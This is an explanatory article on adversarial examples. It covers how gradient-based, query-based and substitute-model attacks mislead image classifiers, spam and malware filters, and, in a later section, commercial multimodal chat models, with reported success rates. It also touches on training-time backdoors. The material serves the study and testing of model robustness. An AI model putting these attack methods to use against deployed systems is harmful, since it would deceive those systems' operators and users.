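# Adversarial examples: how small changes to an input mislead neural networks, from image classifiers to lane markings

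## Image classifiers and what counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong although a person would still judge it correctly. In the best-known case, GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, recognised a panda in a photograph but labelled a near-identical copy "gibbon" with high confidence. The fast gradient sign method produced the copy by shifting every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raised the network's error. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) reprint both images in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

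Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found such inputs for every image network they tried. By then, computer-security researchers had spent about a decade on a similar problem, how spam can be rewritten to get past filters. Adversarial examples also exist for systems that recognize speech, process text or detect malware, but most of the research concerns images. Outside the laboratory, the problem has become most pressing for cars, which use neural networks to read road signs and find the edges of the lane in camera images.

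### Pixels, scores and gradients

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so it has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers commonly divide these values by 255, so that they range from 0 to 1 and adjacent brightness levels differ by about 0.004.

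A classifier is a function that takes the list of numbers representing an image and returns a score for each possible class. A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people interpret as probabilities. The class with the highest probability is the network's label for the image.

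Training usually means finding weights that give a low loss, a number that is small when the network gives the right class a high probability. A common loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The training program computes the gradient, a list of how strongly the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process. After training, researchers measure the test error, the share of unseen images that the network labels wrongly.

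An attacker can do the same calculation with the roles swapped. The weights now stay fixed, and the gradient says how the loss responds to each pixel value. For a small change r, with gradient entries g₁, g₂ and so on,

loss(x + r) ≈ loss(x) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g₃₀₇₂r₃₀₇₂.

If one entry of the gradient is 0.5, raising the corresponding value by 0.01 raises the loss by only about 0.005. But the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once, each in the direction that raises the loss, and the small effects add up. The formula is an approximation that gets worse as the change grows, because the gradient changes with the image.

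### Measuring the change

The difference between the altered input and the original is called the perturbation. Whether a perturbation is "small" depends on how it is measured, and three measures are common. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L0 distance is the number of values that changed.

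Two alterations to the same 32×32 colour image show how far apart these measures can be.

| Alteration | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change all 3,072 values by 8/255 | 0.031 | about 1.74 | 3,072 |
| Take one value from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The single altered value is about thirty times as large a change as the faint shift when measured by L∞, but it is the smaller change by L2 and the smallest possible by L0. Neither ordering is the correct one. A limit on L∞ allows a faint shift everywhere but forbids a single bright dot, and a limit on L0 does the reverse.

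An experiment's perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation it allows. A budget is hard to interpret without knowing which distance measures the perturbation and, for L2, the size of the image. Shifting every pixel value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74 at 32×32 pixels, but about 12.2 at 224×224.

### Four conditions

Write x for the original input, y for its true label and x′ for the altered version. An input x′ that a classifier gets wrong is an adversarial example if

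1. the classifier labels the original x correctly;
2. the change from x to x′ lies within a set stated beforehand, for instance all changes with an L∞ distance of at most ε;
3. the true label of x′ is still y;
4. someone searched for x′ in order to cause the error.

Most published definitions are looser. Szegedy and colleagues required an imperceptibly small perturbation of a correctly classified image. Wiyatno and colleagues require an input that someone designed to cause a mistake and that resembles a valid input to a human, but they don't limit the size of the change. For attacks at test time, *When Not to Classify* (2017) requires the classifier's decision to change to one that differs from what people would agree on.

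An image's true label comes from human judgment, not from the 3,072 numbers that encode it. An experimenter who alters ten thousand test images is unlikely to have people check each one, and keeps the changes small instead. If nobody can see a change, nobody will dispute that the label still applies, which is a large part of why so much of the research uses tiny perturbations.

### What the attacker knows and may change

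The stated set of changes is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of the field's first decade and more, describes the parts in detail.

The goal may be any error at all, or one particular wrong label. Image researchers usually call an attack that aims at a particular label "targeted". (Biggio and Roli keep that word for attacks on particular inputs or users, so the same term can mean different things in the two literatures.)

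In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and so can compute the gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs or a similar model. Biggio and Roli add a grey-box case, where the attacker knows the kind of algorithm, collects similar data, trains a surrogate model and attacks that. Others count surrogate attacks as black-box, since the attacker never has access to the real model's weights. Biggio and Roli also doubt that any attacker starts with no knowledge. Someone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels, and if it classifies animals, can guess what sort of pictures it was trained on.

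The permitted changes depend on the application. A spammer has to keep the sales pitch readable, and altered malware must still run. For images, the usual limit is a maximum size for the perturbation, or a region outside which the pixels must stay unchanged. Biggio and Roli recommend measuring accuracy over a range of maximum sizes, because a classifier that is more accurate than another on unaltered inputs can become less accurate as the perturbations grow.

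### Spam and malware

The first adversarial examples were spam emails. A naive Bayes spam filter gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and blocks a message when the total passes a threshold. The obvious way to evade the filter is to leave the advertisement unchanged and add words that are more common in legitimate mail.

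*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) summarises two attacks on spam filters that John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the POPFile filter, described at a conference at MIT in January 2004. In the first, adding random words to spam got 0.04% of the altered messages delivered. In the second, he sent 10,000 spams padded with random words to a single user, used a hidden remote image to track which ones arrived, and trained a second filter on the results. This gave him a small set of words that could get a spam through, so words found by searching already worked better than random ones. He judged the second method impractical, and a mail program can defeat it by refusing to load remote images.

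The same year, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated the contest as a formal game in which each side has costs and payoffs. One of its test collections held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. A naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, and all 481 once the attacker could add up to 20 words to each. It missed 408 when the attacker could only replace words with synonyms. A filter that anticipated the added words missed 93, about as few as before the attack. The test favoured the defence, though, because each player knew the other's costs and payoffs, and the attacker did not expect the filter to adapt.

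Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) assumed an attacker with less information. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter (a form of logistic regression) on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, then counted how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. With no feedback from the filter, an attacker who compared word frequencies in public texts and in spam needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 29 and 9, but had to send more than 60,000 of them in each case. The maximum-entropy filter was easier to fool this way, although it missed 31% fewer spams than naive Bayes on ordinary mail. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, probably because so much spam already contained them. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial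 Learning*, also from 2005, gave general procedures for learning enough about a linear classifier from outside to attack it.

All these filters were linear. They added up weights, so an attacker who knew the largest weights knew what to change. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and, according to Biggio and Roli, reported in 2013 that their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files against a nonlinear classifier. The attack was a poor test because it suited linear classifiers and nobody had tailored it to the nonlinear one.

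*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) describes a better-aimed attack. The target classifier computes a score g(x), which is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker looks for the input with the lowest score within a distance d_max of the original by repeatedly stepping against the gradient of g and moving the result back within the limit if necessary. The attack continues after the label flips, because a defender could catch an input that has barely crossed the threshold by moving the threshold slightly.

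Biggio and colleagues tried this on PDF malware, with 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The features were counts of structural keywords, and the attacker could only add keywords, because deleting content tends to break the file. Five to ten additions got nearly every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can find. An attacker who trained a surrogate on just 100 files did almost as well. Evading a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel took somewhat more additions. Small neural networks at first seemed much more robust, because their score was nearly flat far from the boundary and so the gradient gave the search no direction. The attack on the networks began to work when the researchers added a term that pulled the altered file towards known harmless ones.

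The paper also contains what may be the first adversarial images of this kind, in which a classifier misclassifies a handwritten 3 as a 7. That classifier was linear, although Biggio and Roli later described these digits as attacks on nonlinear algorithms. The evidence on nonlinear models comes from the PDF files.

### The experiments of 2013 on deep networks

Szegedy and colleagues had not set out to break anything. As Biggio and Roli tell it, they wanted to see what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and expected the background or the shape of the object to change visibly. For an image x and a wrong label l they posed the problem

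minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1,

and solved it approximately with a standard optimisation routine. The changes that came out were nearly invisible.

Most of their numbers are for MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the L2 distance divided by 28. The table gives the average distortion at which each model got every training image wrong.

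| Model | Test error | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features with a softmax on top | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Although one network misread fewer than two in a hundred unseen digits, it got every training digit wrong after a change that averaged about 15 of the 255 brightness levels. It took more than twice as much distortion to make the linear model with the very strong penalty fail as completely, but that model also misread a fifth of ordinary digits.

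They then tested photographs. AlexNet, the convolutional network that had set the standard on the ImageNet collection, labelled a series of pictures it had recognised correctly as "ostrich" after an average distortion of 0.0065, less than two brightness levels. They also built a car detector on QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from some ten million YouTube images, and made it miss cars it had recognised before. The evidence for photographs was thinner than for digits, because the ImageNet average comes from 64 images and the systematic comparisons all used small digit models without convolutional layers. The photographs still made the stronger impression, and reasonably so, since the digits had needed about nine times as much distortion per pixel.

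Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples made for one model would mislead others. Researchers call this transfer. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, then trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other. Test images altered just enough to defeat one of the first two networks misled the other in 26.2% of cases and the third network in only 5.9%. Random noise of about the same size produced error rates of 2.6% and 2.4%. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the perturbations to an average distortion of 0.1, keeping their direction the same, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while those for random noise of that size stayed below 3%.

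Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimally perturbed. The smallest change that misleads a network is a good measure of its sensitivity, but an attacker has no reason to stop there and will instead use the full perturbation allowed to make the error as reliable as possible. More broadly, researchers dispute whether small changes are the right thing to study at all.

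### Hard cases

Random noise is the easiest case to exclude, because nobody searched for it. It is also much less effective. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, to handwritten digits. The digits became hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% right. Perturbations found by search, with a standard deviation near 0.06, brought accuracy to zero. The distinction is less clear if someone draws a million noise patterns and keeps the one that causes an error. That is an inefficient form of search, so the result counts as an adversarial example.

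A natural mistake is not an adversarial example, because it involves no correctly classified original and no alteration. The network with a test error of 1.64%, for example, misreads some digits exactly as they were written. Even a deliberate search through a huge photo collection for pictures that a network gets wrong would find only natural mistakes. Without pairs of images to compare, it would not show what a small change can do.

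Suppose a network labels a patch of coloured static "armadillo" with 99% confidence. An attacker may well have searched for the static, but it has no true label to preserve and need not be based on an original image. According to Biggio and colleagues, such images can be expected because training does little to constrain a classifier's score in regions with hardly any data, so the score there can take almost any value. Failing to reject nonsense is a real fault, but fixing it would not necessarily stop the network from mistaking a panda for a gibbon.

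Too large a change breaks the condition that the true label stay the same. Biggio and colleagues produced a borderline case when they steered the altered 3 towards the look of real 7s, and the result closely resembled a mixture of the two digits. If a person now reads it as a 7, the classifier that answers "7" is right, and if people disagree, there is no true label for the classifier to miss. A budget alone doesn't ensure that the true label stays the same, because the budget can be too large. For example, an L∞ budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to turn any image into uniform grey.

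A visible sticker on a road sign doesn't change the correct label, since drivers still read the sign correctly, but whether the change is small depends on the constraint. A black sticker on a white surface far exceeds an L∞ budget of 8/255, but is allowed under a rule that permits any change within a small patch. Biggio and Roli describe a similar constraint, which freezes the background pixels and lets only the object be manipulated, as a way to make adversarial examples for the real world. The sticker therefore counts as an adversarial example if the experimenter states that the patch is the permitted set and doesn't describe the change as imperceptible.

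Poisoned training data falls outside the definition, because the attacker alters what the model learns from and may leave the later input untouched. Backdoors are less clear-cut. The attacker tampers with a network during training so that a particular mark, such as a small pattern on a stop sign, makes it report a speed limit. In use, this looks just like an adversarial example, because the network reads the clean sign correctly, the mark is small, and a person still sees a stop sign. But the attacker chose the mark first and then trained the network to respond to it, whereas making an adversarial example means searching for a change that exploits a weakness left by ordinary training.

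## How a misleading perturbation is computed and why it transfers

Nearly every method for computing an adversarial example uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, or an estimate of it. The methods differ in how they measure the perturbation, how many steps they take and whether they target a particular wrong label. A classifier that takes four-pixel images can show most of these differences.

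### A four-pixel example

Suppose a classifier multiplies four pixel values by the weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and −0.6 and adds up the results. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. For the pixels (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5) the score is

0.30 − 0.15 + 0.32 − 0.30 = 0.17,

so the image belongs to class A. To lower the score, an attacker moves each pixel against the sign of its weight, which means darkening the first and third pixels and brightening the other two. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the pixels become (0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6) and the score becomes

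0.25 − 0.18 + 0.24 − 0.36 = −0.05,

so the label flips to class B. No pixel has moved by more than 0.1, but together the four moves lower the score by 0.22. There are 16 ways to move every pixel up or down by 0.1, and this is the only one that changes the label. Random noise would therefore usually fail.

The smallest perturbation depends on how distance is measured. Under L∞, shifting every pixel by slightly more than 0.077 is enough. Under L2, the smallest change has a length of about 0.147 and is proportional to the weights, so it moves the third pixel most and the second least. Under L0, the attacker needs to change only one pixel, lowering the third from 0.4 to just below 0.19.

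Close to a given image, a neural network's loss behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient as the weights, even though the network itself is not such a sum.

### Constrained optimisation

The problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed, to find the smallest L2 change r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label l, is hard to solve directly, partly because the label either changes or doesn't, which gives a gradient method nothing to follow. They solved a softer version instead:

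minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here the loss is calculated for the wrong label l, and c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalized. If c is large, the solution stays close to the original and may keep its label, while a small c changes the label but makes the perturbation larger than necessary. The search therefore solves the problem for several values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that produces the label l. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), but a network's loss is not, so the result is an approximation. Each image also requires many gradient calculations.

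### The fast gradient sign method

A much cheaper method came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It calculates the gradient once and takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)).

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and y is the true label. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full budget ε. This is the change that flipped the label in the four-pixel example. For a linear two-class model, no other perturbation within the same L∞ budget increases the loss more. For a deep network, the step only approximates the worst perturbation, but it often works because the network responds almost linearly over such a short distance.

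GoogLeNet labeled the altered panda image a "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The perturbation changed each pixel value by at most 0.007 on the network's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

The panda is only one picture, and the error rates on whole test sets are better evidence. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST digits, Goodfellow and colleagues got the following results:

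- A logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of the altered digits wrong.
- A linear classifier for all ten digits got 99.9% wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%.
- A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A shift of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 brightness levels and is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues considered it fair because nearly all MNIST pixels are either black or white, and people can still read the altered digits easily. But the shift is more than four times the average distortion that the slower search used to mislead a small network on every training digit, so the single step, though fast, doesn't find the smallest perturbation.

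### Repeating small steps

A natural improvement is to take several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y))), starting from x₀ = x.

The step size α is smaller than ε. The clip function moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to that limit and keeps all values within the valid brightness range. This is the iterative fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent is the general form, in which each step ends by moving the image back to the nearest permitted point. For an L2 budget, that means shortening the perturbation to length ε whenever it is longer than ε. Many versions start from a random point within the budget, and some run several times and keep the best result. Biggio and colleagues had already used the same method of stepping and moving back on PDF malware in 2013.

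In the four-pixel example, ten steps of 0.01 reach the same point as one step of 0.1, because the weights are the same everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so taking several smaller steps makes a large difference. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with a budget of 16/255. The network misclassified 49.2% of the images after one step and 99.6% after ten smaller ones.

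### Aiming at a particular label

The formulas for one step and for repeated steps describe untargeted attacks, since they only raise the loss for the true label. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for a chosen label t, which reverses the sign of the step:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓ loss(x, t)).

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones and better measure how much control an attacker has. ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog, so an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the label from one terrier breed to another. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, test only targeted attacks and point out that the choice of target affects the result. They report results for a wrong label picked at random, the wrong label that is easiest to reach, and the one that is hardest.

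Papernot and colleagues developed the saliency map attack for targeted attacks with an L0 budget. It scores each pixel by how much changing it would raise the target class's probability and lower the combined probability of all other classes. A pixel that would not do both scores zero. The attack then alters pixels in order, starting with the highest score, until the label changes. It changes fewer pixels than the fast gradient sign method but takes more computing time.

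### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the search for the smallest perturbation, with a different measure of success. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖r‖₂² + c·f(x + r), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1,

where

f(x′) = max(largest score of any class other than t − score of t, −κ).

The scores are the network's outputs before the softmax. f is positive as long as some other class scores higher than t, and it reaches zero when t ties with the highest-scoring other class. It cannot fall below −κ, so once t leads by κ, changing the image further cannot lower f. Setting κ to zero gives the smallest perturbation, while a larger κ gives a more confident mistake, which is more likely to transfer to another model.

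In this formula, c multiplies the measure of success rather than the size of the change, so a larger c gives success more weight. In the four-pixel example, f can be the score. With c = 0.1, the best compromise lowers the score from 0.17 to about 0.10, and the label doesn't change. The score reaches zero when c is about 0.25. A real attack finds a suitable c by testing values and narrowing the interval that contains it.

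Carlini and Wagner also built versions of their attack for L0 and L∞. They report that the attacks succeeded on every image they tried and, on undefended networks, caused less distortion than earlier attacks in every comparison. In one case, they made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, give a wrong label by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. The attacks became a standard test for proposed defences. The first was defensive distillation, which had stopped earlier attacks.

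### Estimating the gradient from queries

All these methods need the model's weights. An attacker who can only submit images and read the answers can estimate the gradient instead. If raising the first of the four pixels by 0.01 raises the score from 0.170 to 0.175, its weight must be 0.5. In general, for pixel value i and a small number h,

gᵢ ≈ (loss with value i raised by h − loss with value i lowered by h) / 2h.

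This takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for a single gradient of a 32×32 colour image and about 300,000 at 224×224. Practical attacks use fewer queries by changing all the pixels at once in random directions and averaging the results. Other attacks skip the gradient and either keep whichever random changes help or use a search method such as particle swarm optimisation, which researchers have also tried on a car.

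Some services return only a label. An attacker can then start from an image that already has the wrong label and move it towards the original in small steps, using queries to check that the label stays wrong. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes attacks for such restricted conditions and applies them to Google Cloud Vision, a service whose architecture and training data the attackers did not know.

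### Transfer between models

An attacker may not need to query the target model, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. Suppose a second four-pixel classifier has the weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7, and also puts the original image in class A, with a score of 0.31. The perturbation computed for the first classifier has the right sign for three of these weights and the wrong sign for one. It lowers the score by 0.16, to 0.15, so the image stays in class A. If the attacker doubles the perturbation, the score falls to −0.01 and the second classifier also mislabels the image. To transfer, a perturbation therefore only needs to point in roughly the right direction for the other model and be large enough.

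Goodfellow and colleagues argue that models trained for the same task learn similar functions, so a perturbation that misleads one tends to mislead another. A later explanation is that the models rely on the same features of the data.

The results on MNIST are consistent with this. Besides splitting the training data, Szegedy and colleagues compared six models of different design. Adversarial examples made for a network with two layers of 200 units misled a network with two layers of 100 units in 20.3% of cases, but examples made for the smaller network misled the larger one in only 6.6%. Examples made for a heavily penalised linear classifier misled the same two networks in 47% and 48.1% of cases. These examples had the largest perturbations, with an average distortion of 0.14, but random noise more than twice that size misled the two networks at most 5% of the time.

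Goodfellow and colleagues found much stronger transfer between networks that differed only in their random seeds. When they altered digits to fool just one of twelve such networks, using ε = 0.25, the twelve combined misclassified 87.9% of them. Altering the digits to fool all twelve together raised this only to 91.1%. Different kinds of model can also make the same mistake. When a linear classifier and a maxout network both misclassified a digit altered to fool the maxout network, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

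### Training a substitute

Transfer makes it possible to attack a hidden model by training a copy. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this without access to the target's training data:

1. Collect a few images of the right kind, for example ten of each digit.
2. Ask the target to label them, and train a substitute network on the answers.
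3. For each image, create another by taking a small step in the direction in which the substitute's score for the assigned label changes fastest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then run a white-box attack on the substitute and send the results to the target.

The third step concentrates the queries where they are most informative about the target's decision boundary. Random noise did not work as training data because it doesn't resemble the images the target classifies. The number of images doubles each round, but the attacker can limit the number of queries by extending only a random sample of the set.

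Their main target was a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. They supplied its 50,000 training images, but MetaMind chose the architecture and kept it hidden. The classifier was 94.97% accurate. The substitute, which started from 150 images, was only 81.20% accurate, yet the target misclassified 84.24% of the fast-gradient examples made with it at ε = 0.3. A second substitute, which started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, classified 67% of ordinary digits correctly, and 78.72% of its adversarial examples transferred. A substitute evidently doesn't have to be a good classifier, as long as its gradients point in similar directions to the target's.

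Against a similar target that Papernot and colleagues trained locally, raising the perturbation budget ε from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the transfer rate from 22.35% to 85.22%. They also tried nine substitute architectures at ε = 0.4 and concluded that the choice has a limited effect. The effect seems larger than that, because the transfer rate ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and the best substitute had the same architecture as the target.

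With logistic regression substitutes, 96.19% of adversarial examples fooled a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% fooled one hosted by Google. These results are less surprising given that the researchers attacked models in their own accounts, trained on data they had supplied. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that Amazon's service also used logistic regression.

Copying a very large target model is impractical. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) estimates that only a handful of companies could train a substitute for GPT-3. Recent attacks on large models instead use image models that anyone can download.

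### One perturbation for many images

A perturbation can also carry over from one image to another. In the four-pixel example, the same change lowers every image's score by 0.22, so it changes the classification of every image that scores between 0 and 0.22. The logistic regression model for 3s and 7s shows this on real data. Adding a single pattern, given by the signs of the weights, to images of one digit and subtracting it from images of the other raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

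Researchers call such a pattern a universal perturbation. In a deep network, the best perturbation differs from image to image, but these perturbations overlap enough that one pattern can fool a model on most images. An attacker can compute it by finding a single r that raises the average loss over a large collection of images. It then works on images the attacker has never seen, with no further calculation.

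### Transfer between current vision models

Wang and colleagues compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. The table gives the percentage of images that each of four models misclassified when the attacker had access only to ResNet-50 and the budget was 16/255. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The last model was trained on adversarial examples.

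| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 40.0 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 |

A perturbation computed in ten plain steps almost always misleads ResNet-50 but transfers less well than one computed in a single step, because the extra steps fit it to peculiarities of that network. Momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each step, reduces this effect. OPS, the most successful attack in the comparison, combines gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image, so the perturbation depends less on any one version. The 40% in the last column probably consists mostly of images that the model gets wrong even without an attack, since the rates count all errors and hardly vary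 among the weaker attacks.

Transferring a chosen label is much harder. Attacks designed to do this made ViT output the chosen label for 0.7% to 32.5% of images, and the adversarially trained model for at most 0.2%. OPS was not designed for targeted attacks, but it made the adversarially trained model output the chosen label for 45.2% of images.

The commercial models of 2025 and 2026 accept images together with text and answer in sentences. Attacks on them usually start from CLIP, a family of public models that match pictures with captions. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three CLIP models to alter photographs so that other models would describe a different scene chosen by the attacker. With a budget of 16/255, their attack succeeded in an average of 77.1% of cases across ten commercial models, including 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and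 80.9% for Gemini 3.1. Two attacks published in 2025 succeeded in only 2.1% and 0.6% of cases on the same ten models, so an older attack's failure is weak evidence that a model is resistant.

The criterion for success was fairly loose: a language model had to rate the description of the altered image above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, for similarity to that of the target scene. In another test, which doesn't depend on that threshold, six commercial models answered questions about images, and their average accuracy fell from 60.7% on ordinary images to 16.1% on altered ones. More reasoning didn't reliably help. For GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with a high reasoning setting.

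*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes an altered image of a panda that commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all describe as a dog. Such examples show that the effect persists in ordinary chat interfaces, but they don't show how often it occurs.

Smaller perturbations transfer much less reliably. When Nie and colleagues halved the perturbation limit to 8/255, average success fell from 81.4% to 47.7% on six of the commercial models, and from 79.7% to 25% on Kimi K2.5. Even at 16/255, about half the attacks failed on Seed 2.0, a model outside the commercial group. Attacks also still work better when the attacker knows something about the target. In *ADVEDM* (2025), two attacks meant to change how a model perceives particular objects in a scene had success rates about 20% and 30% lower on commercial models than when the attacker had partial knowledge of the target.

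## Explanations from linearity and high dimension

An image classifier works in a space with thousands of dimensions, and people have poor intuitions about such spaces. Several explanations of adversarial examples start from this high dimensionality, but they differ on what else must be true of the network or the images for a tiny change to alter a label.

### Rare pockets of error

Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network could label new images so well and still mislabel near-copies of them. They suggested that the misleading inputs lie in "pockets" so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, but so densely scattered that there is one near almost every image. They compared them to the rational numbers (ratios of whole numbers), which can be found arbitrarily close to any point on the number line.

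Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the comparison into a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative, correctly for every irrational number and incorrectly for every rational one. A number picked at random from the line is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier gets a perfect test score. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number, so an arbitrarily small change can produce an error. A classifier can therefore be highly accurate and still have errors close to every input. The example doesn't explain why training would produce such a function, and the only explanation Szegedy and colleagues could offer was the strong nonlinearity of deep networks.

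They also calculated the most that each layer of AlexNet could stretch a perturbation. The limits for its eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A small product would have ruled out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't prove that they exist, because there may be no perturbation that reaches the limit at every layer.

Errors seem to fill broad regions of input space rather than small pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed a handwritten 4 by increasing amounts in one direction and tracked a maxout network's scores for the ten classes. The scores changed along nearly straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of perturbation sizes, whereas a small pocket would soon have ended. Transfer is also hard to explain with small pockets, since separately trained networks would need to have them in the same places.

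### Many small shifts that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed almost the opposite explanation, that networks are too linear. Their argument has three premises:

1. Near a given image, the network's score is roughly a weighted sum of the input values.
2. There are many inputs, and the weights on them are not negligible on average.
3. The budget limits how far each value may move, but not how many values may move.

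With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, an attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values. If m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, a single brightness level, the shift is

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

In a two-class logistic regression model, that is enough to turn 95% confidence in the right class into 95% confidence in the wrong one.

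If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The sum of n equal terms with random signs is typically about √n times the size of one term, so the shift is only

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The aligned perturbation is therefore √n, or about 388, times as effective as a random one of the same size. (This ratio assumes that all weights have the same magnitude. If they follow a bell curve, it is about 310.) The difference explains why random noise so rarely changes a label. It also fits a control experiment in which Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with random noise added to every pixel. Depending on the type of noise, the network still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of fast-gradient digits, about as many as without the noise training.

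The first premise is plausible because engineers design networks to be nearly linear. Units that pass positive values through unchanged are easier to train than units whose output flattens out, and engineers tune even the latter to stay mostly in the range where they are nearly linear. The fast gradient sign method treats the network as linear and works on many models, which Goodfellow and colleagues count as evidence for the premise. They also tested a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model that responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern. At ε = 0.25 it got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. Such networks generalise poorly, however, and researchers who tried to train deeper versions could not get them to fit even the training data well.

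A single gradient step can also succeed against a curved function if the slope stays steep for the length of the step, so its success is weaker evidence for linearity than it looks.

### Linear models that resist

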